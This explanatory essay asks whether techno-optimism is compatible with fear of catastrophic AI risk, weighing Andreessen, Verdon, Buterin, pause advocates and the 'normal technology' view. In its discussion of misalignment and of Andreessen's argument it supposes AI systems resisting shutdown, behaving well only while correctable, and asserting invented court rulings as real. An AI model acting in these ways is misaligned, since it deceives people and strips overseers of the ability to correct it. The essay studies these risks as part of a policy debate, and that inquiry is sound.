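# Techno-optimism and catastrophic AI risk: whether the two are compatible

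## What techno-optimism and catastrophic AI risk mean

Techno-optimism is the view that technology has done, and will do, much more good than harm. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or permanent tyranny. Its most severe form is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

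Alarm about AI began among technology enthusiasts. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces today's AI safety movement to the Extropians, an email list of the mid-1990s whose members hoped that technology would free people from their biological limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. Other members included Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that "the Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach, as fast as possible, the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would transform the world. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants development to stop. Justen adds that the typical AI safety advocate still likes most technology and enjoys riding in driverless taxis.

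Some prominent techno-optimists, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, treat the fear of catastrophic AI risk as an enemy of progress. Whether they are right depends first on what each side means.

### What a techno-optimist believes

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), calls techno-optimism a stance, meaning a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person commits to over time. He says techno-optimists believe that good does or will prevail over bad, and that technology plays a key part in this. To defend the stance, he argues, they have to establish what the facts are or will be and which values to judge them by, and show that the good outweighs the bad by those values and that technology has a lot to do with it. His model case is Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, which argues that a long list of measures, including life expectancy, child mortality, infectious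 disease and poverty, have all improved greatly over the past 250 to 300 years.

Danaher's definition of techno-optimism is more demanding than everyday usage. As Königs explains in a reply to him, the everyday view is that technology makes the world better, while Danaher's also requires that it make the world good. Someone who thinks that technology does far more good than harm, but that the world is miserable and will stay that way, is a techno-optimist only in the everyday sense. A person who finds the present miserable but expects technology to fix that can still be a techno-optimist in both senses.

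Techno-optimism also varies in strength. In its strong form, good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for that. In the moderate form, good is more likely than not to prevail, and technology is important. In the weak form, it is possible that good will prevail by a small margin, and technology helps but isn't decisive. Someone can also be optimistic about the present without being optimistic about the future, for example by thinking that these are the best times in history and that they could end soon.

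Much of the quarrel over AI comes from confusing three claims that all go by the name "techno-optimism". The most modest is that technology as a whole has done more good than harm. A much bolder claim is that every individual technology does more good than harm. The third is that progress turns out well without steering, so nobody has to choose which technologies to develop, in what order or under what rules.

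Danaher thinks techno-optimism is most interesting as a view about technology as a whole rather than single gadgets. He concedes to its critics that people can often use technologies for good or ill, and gives the nuclear bomb as an example of a destructive one. Some credit the bomb with preventing wars between great powers, but he finds it a stretch to call it good all things considered. If people can invent things like that, invention alone doesn't justify optimism. It also matters how a society selects which ideas to build. Markets select for profit, democracies for popularity, scientific institutions for ideas that survive testing, and regulators for compliance with rules. None of them selects specifically for what does good, though Danaher allows a rough correlation between what they select for and what does good.

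Some techno-optimists are determinists, who think technological development is at least partly beyond human control and expect it to save people from themselves. Danaher considers this confidence indefensible because nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead. He defends a more modest optimism, which holds that a good future is possible, perhaps probable, and depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together. He also argues that believing this makes people more likely to work together towards that future. The cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus took a similar position in *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, his response to Andreessen's 2023 manifesto for techno-optimism. Marcus calls himself a techno-optimist too, but complains that Andreessen left out Chernobyl, thalidomide and the airworthiness rules that keep flying so safe. For Marcus, optimism means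 working on the risks so that the promised benefits arrive.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Fears of AI catastrophe follow three main routes. One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Developers do not write a modern system's aims into it directly. They train it, adjusting its internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, and a system can score well in training for reasons that lead it to behave differently later. Engineers can correct this in a weak system. The worry concerns superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, because almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off, and a superintelligent system might be able to prevent that. Kaste (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that some of those who want to slow AI development think the machine-learning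 methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder to work out, and that safety researchers see a chance that a superhuman AI would act quickly to wipe out humanity.

In misuse, the AI does what its user wants, but the user wants to do serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid. So far, a group that hoped to start a pandemic has needed skilled biologists, few of whom would help. An AI system that could supply the missing expertise would weaken that protection for every such group with access to it. Justen lists engineered pandemics among the concerns that now unite much of the AI safety movement.

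Concentration of power is the danger that a few people, firms or states gain control that others can no longer check. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, strike or change sides. If AI could do their work, a government or company might no longer need their consent, and the resulting tyranny could last a very long time. The fear dates back at least to OpenAI's founding. According to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the factions by the news agency AFP, OpenAI's founders and backers set it up partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Justen writes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted to stop Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, which Google had bought, from creating an "AGI (artificial general intelligence) dictatorship".

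All of these fears concern who controls the technology. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier labs. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Frontier labs mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access, which lets them watch for abuse and cut off customers. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download the model, run it privately and alter it, including its safeguards, and cannot recall the copies. People who chiefly fear misuse therefore tend to worry that too many people will control powerful AI, while people who chiefly fear tyranny tend to worry that too few will. If a superintelligence were misaligned, nobody would control it.

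### What it would take for the two to be compatible

The word "compatible" can refer to logic, to evidence or to practice, and the answer need not be the same in each case.

Two beliefs are logically consistent if both could be true together. A doctor might campaign for childhood vaccines, want more nuclear power stations, and want a ban on experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily. She can believe without contradiction that technology has been good on balance, because a total can be large and positive while one item in it is negative. Similarly, someone can value past inventions and think that building superintelligence with present methods would do more harm than good. If the doctor believed that every technology is good on balance, she would have to drop either that belief or her objection to the virus experiments. Someone alarmed about superintelligence would face the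 same choice. Their alarm also conflicts with the claim that progress turns out well without steering, since they think that unsteered progress could end in disaster.

A sum over past inventions leaves out an AI catastrophe because none has happened, but in a sum that includes the future, one could outweigh everything else. How optimistic someone can be about the future therefore depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Danaher's strong form of optimism, on which good will certainly prevail, is incompatible with any real chance of extinction. Someone who puts that chance at one in five, and expects things to go well otherwise, can still hold the moderate form. Someone who puts it at nine in ten can hold only the weak form, on which a good future is possible and people should work for it.

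Evidential fit is harder to settle. Two beliefs can be consistent while one counts against the other, as "he has never missed a train" counts against "he will miss this one". The record of past progress lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe exactly when that record is more likely in a world where AI turns out safe than in one where it turns out catastrophic. If AI resembles electricity or the steam engine, societies that coped with those will probably cope with AI, and the record is real evidence. If the danger comes from something that no earlier machine had, such as aims of its own and the ability to outwit its makers, then three centuries of progress are about equally likely either way and are hardly evidence at all. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which earlier technologies, if any, AI resembles. Danaher also cautions that without reliable probabilities, neither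 optimism nor pessimism about the distant future is fully warranted.

Techno-optimism and concern about catastrophic AI risk are compatible in practice if their policy programmes can be carried out together. A government could subsidise reactors, speed up vaccine approval and restrict the training of superintelligence, all in the same year. Conflicts arise when both programmes are about AI itself. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes one camp that wants to slow development and act globally to keep control, and another that treats China as an adversary to beat in a race and dismisses safety rules set in advance as roadblocks. A country cannot fully pursue both courses, yet according to the same paper, many of the big players "want to believe both at the same time". Defensive acceleration, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency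 platform Ethereum, is one attempt at a programme that both techno-optimists and people worried about AI risk could support.

### The factions in late 2026

Journalists usually divide the debate into two camps. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls this nonsense. eNCA adds a cautious middle group. Its "doomers" include Amodei and Yudkowsky, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. Its accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few restrictions, include Huang, Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and the start-up investor Garry Tan. They also include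 Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks their warnings are overblown. The accelerationists call the other side a well-financed "cult" and a front for companies that hope to crush rivals through regulation. eNCA's middle group consists of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, which under Altman talks about the dangers while speeding up development.

The word "doomer" is applied to people who disagree widely, including both Amodei, whose company builds some of the most powerful AI in the world, and people who want nobody to build it. Nate Soares, whom Kaste interviewed, belongs to the second group and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Justen reports that many in Yudkowsky's circle consider Anthropic hypocritical. Others in the safety movement, especially around the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defend the company as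 a cautious actor that can do safety research on the most advanced models, press competitors to match its commitments, and warn governments if something goes wrong. Justen discloses working at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds.

Several groups do not fit on the spectrum from doomers to boosters. Researchers on ethics and bias, such as Timnit Gebru, object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. The wider left-leaning coalition around them is often more hostile to AI products than the people who fear extinction are. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopia and doom, and hold that AI is a "normal technology", transformative in the way electricity was.

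Populists have become more prominent in the debate over AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an attempt by Sacks and his allies to stop American states from regulating AI, after a campaign that put the nationalist Steve Bannon on the same side as the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes conservatives who worry about jobs, children and local communities, and about vast power in the hands of "a tiny and unaccountable elite". Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, describes "AI populists" who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense. In the United States they have mostly opposed AI through protests and votes against data centres, though someone also threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house.

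Nearly every camp fears concentrated power, but they differ over whose power they fear. Populists fear the technology companies. According to Justen, accelerationists fear that governments will use AI rules to gain Orwellian control, and that established firms will use them to shut out small competitors and open-source developers. The safety movement began with the fear that nobody would control AI, and has since come to fear control by a small group as well.

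## The case for building AI as fast as possible

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known case for speed in two essays of 2023. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the first, a 7,000-word piece published in June, because he thought a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington. The second, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), followed in October and is a creed for technology in general, with dozens of sentences that begin "We believe". In it he describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life". His list of the names this campaign has gone by starts with "existential risk" and also includes sustainability, tech ethics and de-growth. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen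 on the importance of techno-optimism*, the pro-growth writer James Pethokoukis said he had yet to find a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with.

### Growth, intelligence and the cost of delay

Andreessen begins the manifesto's economic argument with growth, which he thinks everything good depends on. He says growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are having fewer children and resources are limited, so lasting growth has to come from technology. He argues that markets then spread the gains, citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that inventors keep about 2 per cent of the value their technologies create and the rest goes to everyone else. If that holds for AI, the public loses about fifty times as much from a delay as the companies do.

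Most people who fear an AI catastrophe could accept nearly all of this. Nordhaus's figure is an average over past innovations of how buyers and sellers divide a gain, so it offers little evidence about harm to outsiders. Andreessen goes further, claiming that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused. He cites the Green Revolution, which relieved hunger by raising crop yields, and vaccines, which curbed epidemics. In each case people survived the problem long enough to invent the remedy, which would be impossible after extinction.

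Andreessen's argument is stronger on nuclear power. He blames its decline on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that nobody should do something until they can show it is safe. He calls the failure to build reactors perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Coal and gas plants filled much of the gap, and their pollution kills people every year. A rule based only on the harm of acting, and not on the harm of holding back, is a bad one, and many people alarmed about AI agree with him about reactors. But someone who drops the rule still has to weigh both kinds of harm, and the answer may differ between technologies.

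In the June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen argues that intelligence improves everything else. More intelligent people tend to do better at school and at work, live longer and manage their money better. AI could extend that advantage to everyone. Every child would have an endlessly patient tutor, and every scientist would have a tireless collaborator. He expects AI advisers to make wars less deadly by saving presidents and generals from terrible decisions. He says intelligence has already raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. That looks far too high. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, one of the manifesto's "patron saints", puts the rise in rich countries since 1800 at about thirtyfold, which would support his argument just as well.

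The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay line by line, objects that human intelligence also produced instruments of destruction. A deeper problem is that Andreessen takes for granted that AI will serve its users' aims. People benefit from their own intelligence because it serves their aims, and they benefit from an AI system's intelligence in the same way only if it does too. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), a conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he was still describing AI as something that augments human thinking more than it replaces it. His argument is strong if AI stays like that, but if companies build systems that act on their own, extra intelligence helps only as far as those systems have the right aims.

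Andreessen's moral case for speed is that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so slowing it down means that some people die whom it would have saved. In the manifesto he calls such deaths "a form of murder". The word is excessive, since it would also make murderers of voters who would rather fund schools than medical research. But he is right that people will die because of delay, even if nobody can identify them, and anyone who proposes a pause should estimate how many. However, he counts only those deaths. If building AI faster makes a catastrophe more likely, the deaths from that added risk count too, and whether speed would save lives overall depends on numbers that he does not give.

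How much harm a delay does also depends on what it delays. Driverless cars can prevent crashes without superintelligence. One reader, replying to the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, estimated that economic growth would rise comfortably above 5 per cent a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, because businesses would keep finding uses for it in robotics and elsewhere. The same reader doubted that any proposed pause could stop the improvement completely. Andreessen has since named regulation, policy choices and infrastructure among the biggest barriers to AI (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026, *Beyond P(doom)*). If hospitals, regulators and power grids are already the bottleneck, releasing the next model later would cause fewer deaths than the manifesto implies.

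### Whether AI can have aims of its own

Andreessen argues that the fear of extinction from AI rests on a category error. He writes that animals want to survive because they evolved to over billions of years, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone, and it will no more come to life than a toaster will. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, complains that Andreessen says nothing else about the danger itself and otherwise only psychoanalyzes the people who worry about it.

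The argument depends on two meanings of "goal". A goal can be a felt desire, and perhaps no AI has any. A system can also have a goal in the sense that it picks actions that bring about a certain result and changes them when something gets in the way. A chess program has the goal of winning in this second sense, even though it feels no desire to win. The worry about misalignment depends only on the second sense, so it applies whether or not the system is alive.

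The toaster comparison has also become less convincing. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), Andreessen himself discusses coding agents, AI programs that carry out long software tasks largely on their own. An agent that tries one route, fails and tries another is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters, even if a person gave it the goal.

Andreessen could argue more narrowly that evolution gave animals a fear of death, and some of them a taste for dominance, but that training an AI system need not produce either. That does make the killer robots of films less likely. People who fear misalignment reply that they never assumed such instincts, since avoiding shutdown would help a system achieve almost any aim. Researchers can investigate whether real systems come to reason and act this way, but a definition of life cannot settle the question in advance.

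Owning a system is also not the same as controlling it. Jacobs points out in his notes on the essay that language models had already surprised their makers, for instance by inventing court rulings and then asserting they were real. He adds that Andreessen calls AI infinitely compassionate in one passage and mere code in another. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he is objecting to Andreessen's reasoning.

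Andreessen asks what would prove people who warn of AI catastrophe wrong. He calls their position unscientific because they offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when danger is near. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) repeated the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the start-up Mechanize, and its critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They say the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for them to answer.

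Nobody can test a prediction of extinction and report the result, but the claims that lead up to it are easier to test. If more capable models proved steadily easier to steer, and hard testing turned up fewer unintended aims in them, the case for alarm would weaken. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that they were wrong to count only empirical evidence. That seems fair, though arguments about machines that nobody has built can go far wrong without such evidence. Andreessen's optimism is also hard to test. He has "no question" that a world full of AI will be much safer than today's, and the only full test of that is to build such a world.

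### Misuse, China and Andreessen's plan

Andreessen concedes one of the dangers, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He does not think a ban could prevent this, because AI is not a rare material like plutonium and anyone can learn to build it from free courses. Stopping them would take something like a world government that watched every computer. He would rather enforce existing laws against hacking, bank theft and bioweapons, and use AI for defence.

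Prosecution is a poor deterrent for someone willing to die, and it cannot undo a pandemic. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, after an interview on a16z's policy agenda, the host similarly argues that prevention is the only really viable solution where AI companies' secretive research could cause irreversible harm. The contrast with plutonium holds for copying and running a small model, but it is weaker for training one of the best. That takes tens of thousands of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, as the crypto site Coincu notes in *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*. A government could track those chips without watching every computer, though people who distrust governments will doubt that it would stop there.

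His plan has five parts. Big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but without rules that protect them from competitors. Start-ups should be free to compete, with no government help. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Governments should work with companies to strengthen defences in each area of risk. The United States and its allies should win the race against China, whose Communist Party, he says, sees AI as a tool for controlling the country's population. His proposal on defence is close to Buterin's defensive acceleration. The two differ mainly on whether anything else should slow down in the meantime.

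The argument about China is a strong answer to the fear of tyranny. If somebody is going to have the most powerful AI, most people in democracies would prefer that it not be an authoritarian state. But the argument does not address misalignment, because it assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will be able to control it. It also fits awkwardly with Andreessen's distrust of any single centre of power. In the manifesto he praises decentralisation and says that central planners always know too little, but he also wants Western AI to achieve "absolute global dominance".

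### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen also explains calls for regulation using the economists' idea of "Baptists and bootleggers", named after two groups that gained from America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists sincerely thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers grew rich by selling it illegally. In the AI debate, he says, the Baptists are people who truly believe in existential risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that shut out start-ups and open-source rivals. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. It was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger. He adds that people with salaries or grants for AI safety work are probably bootleggers too, and that the movement has become an apocalyptic cult.

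The charge returned in 2026, when leaders of AI companies began to talk about coordinating to slow down. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists several versions of it in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Some critics think the companies are advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone would presumably also be capable of routine office work. Others think the companies want to distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition.

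Alexander answers that people with nothing to gain are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and would not sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

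Alexander also shows that the worry came before the companies. Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he told an interviewer he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired an adviser, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. This history makes it less likely that the warnings began as a campaign for regulatory capture, since they started years before he had a company to protect.

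This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is correct, since a survey records what researchers believe, and large groups of sincere experts have been wrong before. The accusation is limited too, because motives affect how far to trust someone's word but have no bearing on an argument whose steps anyone can check. Andreessen himself writes that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives. If motives did decide the matter, they would also count against him, since his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME. They would count against Yann LeCun as well, who is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

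Part of his warning holds despite Alexander's reply. Regulatory capture does not require a plot, and the Baptists in the original story were sincere. Amodei may have been sincere since 2013, and a licensing scheme he supports could still drive out small competitors. (Dodd-Frank is a shaky example, since banks may have grown after it for other reasons.) That is a reason to examine who would have to comply with a proposed rule and what it would cost them. Andreessen allows that bootleggers can exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right, so by his own account capture doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

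### Verdon's effective accelerationism

The manifesto's list of patron saints begins with @BasedBeffJezos, the account of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google and now runs the hardware start-up Extropic. He is the leading voice of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a name that plays on effective altruism, the charitable movement from which many AI safety advocates come. *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* (2026) describes e/acc's Twitter following as a haphazard mix of start-up founders, far-right exhibitionists and famous venture capitalists, with rebellion as the central tenet.

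Unlike Andreessen, who argues from economics, Verdon argues from physics. He and a co-author who posts as bayeslord set out the argument online in 2022. They hold that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself into forms that are good at capturing that energy and giving it off as heat. They draw on the physicist Jeremy England, who has proposed that life arose in this way. In their account, living things capture more energy than rocks, and civilisations with markets and machines capture more still. They conclude that the universe tends towards growth and greater intelligence, and that people should help this along by building AI and spreading into space.

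Even if all the physics is right, the last step does not follow. As David Hume observed in the eighteenth century, facts about what *is* the case cannot establish what people *ought* to do without some added value. If the laws of physics guarantee growth, no movement is needed to promote it, and if they don't, people must decide whether to pursue it on grounds other than thermodynamics. Measured by energy use alone, a galaxy of machines with nobody left to enjoy it might rank above a thriving human civilisation.

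Verdon apparently does not want that galaxy. A reader defending e/acc in the comments on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports him as saying that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The argument was missing a value of this kind, but adding it makes the thermodynamics unnecessary. The question is then whether building AI quickly will lead to more consciousness or less, which is much the same question that people who fear extinction are asking.

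A stronger version of the argument appeals to competition between societies instead of the will of the universe. Andreessen writes that societies, like sharks, "grow or die". Those that refuse powerful technology lose out to those that adopt it, so anyone who wants their values to last should live in a society that grows. This version bases its "ought" on something people want, and the inference is sound as far as it goes. But a society won't last if it builds something that destroys it, and competition favours whatever spreads best, which may not be human beings.

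Verdon has been less absolute in argument than his slogans suggest. In an earlier debate, he faced Connor Leahy, who campaigns for controls on AI. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, whose author leans slightly towards e/acc in practice, reports that Verdon dodged for some time before accepting that some technologies might deserve a ban. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a more critical review, asks him to own or disown each of his positions and not to get carried away with physics metaphors. If some technologies may deserve a ban, e/acc has no general principle against banning superintelligence, and the dispute is about whether superintelligence deserves one.

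The reader who defended Verdon thought the real division was over whether markets align behaviour by themselves. Accelerationists argue that customers abandon products that harm them and that rivals hold back any company that grows too strong. A central regulator, by contrast, gives anyone who wants control a single institution to capture. Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to all eight billion people, so everyone ends up with it. Tesla, for example, started with an expensive sports car and then moved to cheaper models.

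Markets discipline sellers when customers can see the damage and go elsewhere, but they are much worse at preventing harm to people who bought nothing, and they correct mistakes only after they happen. Competition can also push companies to take less care over safety, which is the arms race that Amodei feared in 2017. Using a product is also different from having power over it, because a company can sell one model to the whole world and keep a stronger one for itself.

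### The debate with Buterin

Verdon and Vitalik Buterin argued these points in person in March 2026, on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) frames the central question as whether anyone can steer acceleration. Both men want technology to advance and regard monopoly control of AI as a serious danger. Buterin does not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

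They disagree about pace and about what to accelerate. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin said that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable, so the charge that he wants to stop progress fits him poorly. He also questioned whether humanity can choose the eight-year path. That doubt weakens his case, because a slower schedule does little good if nobody can enforce it.

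*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* reports Verdon's view that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or clever design can concentrate it, and that slowing down to build safeguards would let less scrupulous developers pull ahead. The article adds an e/acc objection to Buterin's preferred tools, such as using blockchains to distribute decisions about AI. The objection is that these tools work at the level of software, while real power lies with the few companies that can afford the chips. This is a fair criticism of Buterin, but it also applies to Verdon's argument. If only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, competition may not spread power very far. The article notes that the internet did decentralise information for a while, as people had expected, before a handful of platforms took over.

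### The reaction to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

The e/acc movement had faded by the time leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown. *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* describes it as mostly dead and hardly mentioned on Twitter or the popular technology podcasts. Its aims lasted longer at a16z. Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of the firm's crypto arm and a co-host of the Buterin debate, discussed a pause with Theo Jaffee in an episode called *The Case Against an AI Pause*, which appears alongside a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

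Improve the News' *Anthropic Urges AI Labs to Pause Frontier Development* sums up the reply to Anthropic from other opponents of a slowdown. They say the case for a pause depends on a series of premises, each building on the last, that real machine-learning systems have already disproved. They also argue that a pause would make the world more dangerous, because defences against misuse improve through hands-on experience, and that it is backwards to regulate something nobody has built.

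The point about experience is the strongest of these. People learn to secure systems by working with them, and nobody can find all the faults of the next generation of models by studying the present one. But this supports advancing in steps, with time to examine each new model, at least as much as it supports moving at full speed. The complaint about piled-up premises also applies to the accelerationists, whose case depends on AI remaining a tool, defences keeping pace with attackers, and competition restraining whoever is in the lead. Evidence from today's systems cannot disprove a prediction about much more capable ones.

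In a16z's April 2026 episode, Andreessen argued that utopians and doomers both expect change too soon, because eight billion people are messy and slow to adapt. This forecast is more moderate than the one in his manifesto, which foresaw an "intelligence takeoff" to unimagined heights. It is also a more serious answer to fears of sudden upheaval than his comparison of AI to a toaster, but an engineered virus could cause a catastrophe however slowly people adapt to AI.

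Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously have also opposed a pause. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe should oppose one. He thinks the idea's current popularity will not last, that governments would probably implement a pause in ways that set safety back, and that the campaign for one is doing lasting damage to the politics of AI. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that he mostly asserts these claims without arguing for them, and that he calls supporters of a data-centre moratorium Luddites without following this up. Because Leicht objects only to the remedy, someone could accept his whole argument and still think Andreessen wrong about the danger.

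## The view that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies

Some optimists accept that AI is dangerous but expect societies to handle the danger much as they handled those of electricity, cars and new drugs. Andreessen also appeals to history, but he expects more technology to solve the problems by itself, while these optimists think solving them will take work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote the fullest version of the argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count both electricity and the internet as "normal", and object to viewing AI as something like a separate species.

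### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into stages. Researchers invent a method that gives AI a new capability, and companies build products around it. A few people start using the products, and eventually whole organisations rearrange their work to get the most out of them. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give an example from programming, where the language model is the capability and a code editor with AI built in is the product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps for themselves, and the last stage might be software tailored to each person.

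AI models can improve faster than organizations can adopt them. A company can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators. Factories likewise took decades to gain much from electricity. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, and the large gains came only after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

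In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

If AI spreads this slowly, people have time to find faults while the stakes are low, and regulators can write rules for products that already exist. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to give an AI system important decisions only after it has behaved well in minor ones. This practice would catch a system that misunderstands its instructions, but not one that behaves well only while people can still correct it.

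*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that proponents of the normal-technology view wrongly infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. The objection is sound, since a technology can start slowly and still end up unlike anything before it. The reply's author nevertheless suspects that the policies these proponents recommend may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is abnormal, the argument goes, the West can't safely slow down its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

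Narayanan and Kapoor have since called their own worldview almost tautological. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say it is still worth stating because it contrasts with the superintelligence worldview, which seems just as self-evident to those who hold it. But a near-tautology gives no reassurance. The argument is reassuring only if AI's dangers have to pass through the same slow stages as its benefits, a claim that could turn out to be false.

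### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before doing harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with their essay about jobs but not about danger. He noted that growth and unemployment still looked ordinary, but argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers do not know in advance what it will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan replied, in a May 2026 essay on their site *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument from slow diffusion had only been about the labour market. Their case on misuse depends on the offence–defence balance (whether a technology makes attacking or protecting easier for the same effort) and on how well society prepares.

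They call this preparation resilience, and contrast it with non-proliferation, which means keeping most people from getting dangerous capabilities. To guard against a pandemic, for example, non-proliferation might mean restricting which AI models companies can release. Resilience might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, cleaning indoor air and making vaccines faster. The last two would also help against a natural outbreak.

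Kapoor and Narayanan think non-proliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. These efforts worked as well as they did because bombs need enriched uranium. Like Andreessen, Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent chokepoint for AI, and add that rival states can match the best models within months.

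They also consider a government intervention "extraordinary", and therefore harder to justify, to the extent that it restricts activity because of harms that have not yet happened, puts the burden on companies instead of on the people who would do the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency orders. They rate voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and say that, done well, it could give defenders time to prepare. They regard export controls on chips as modest too, but doubt that these can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

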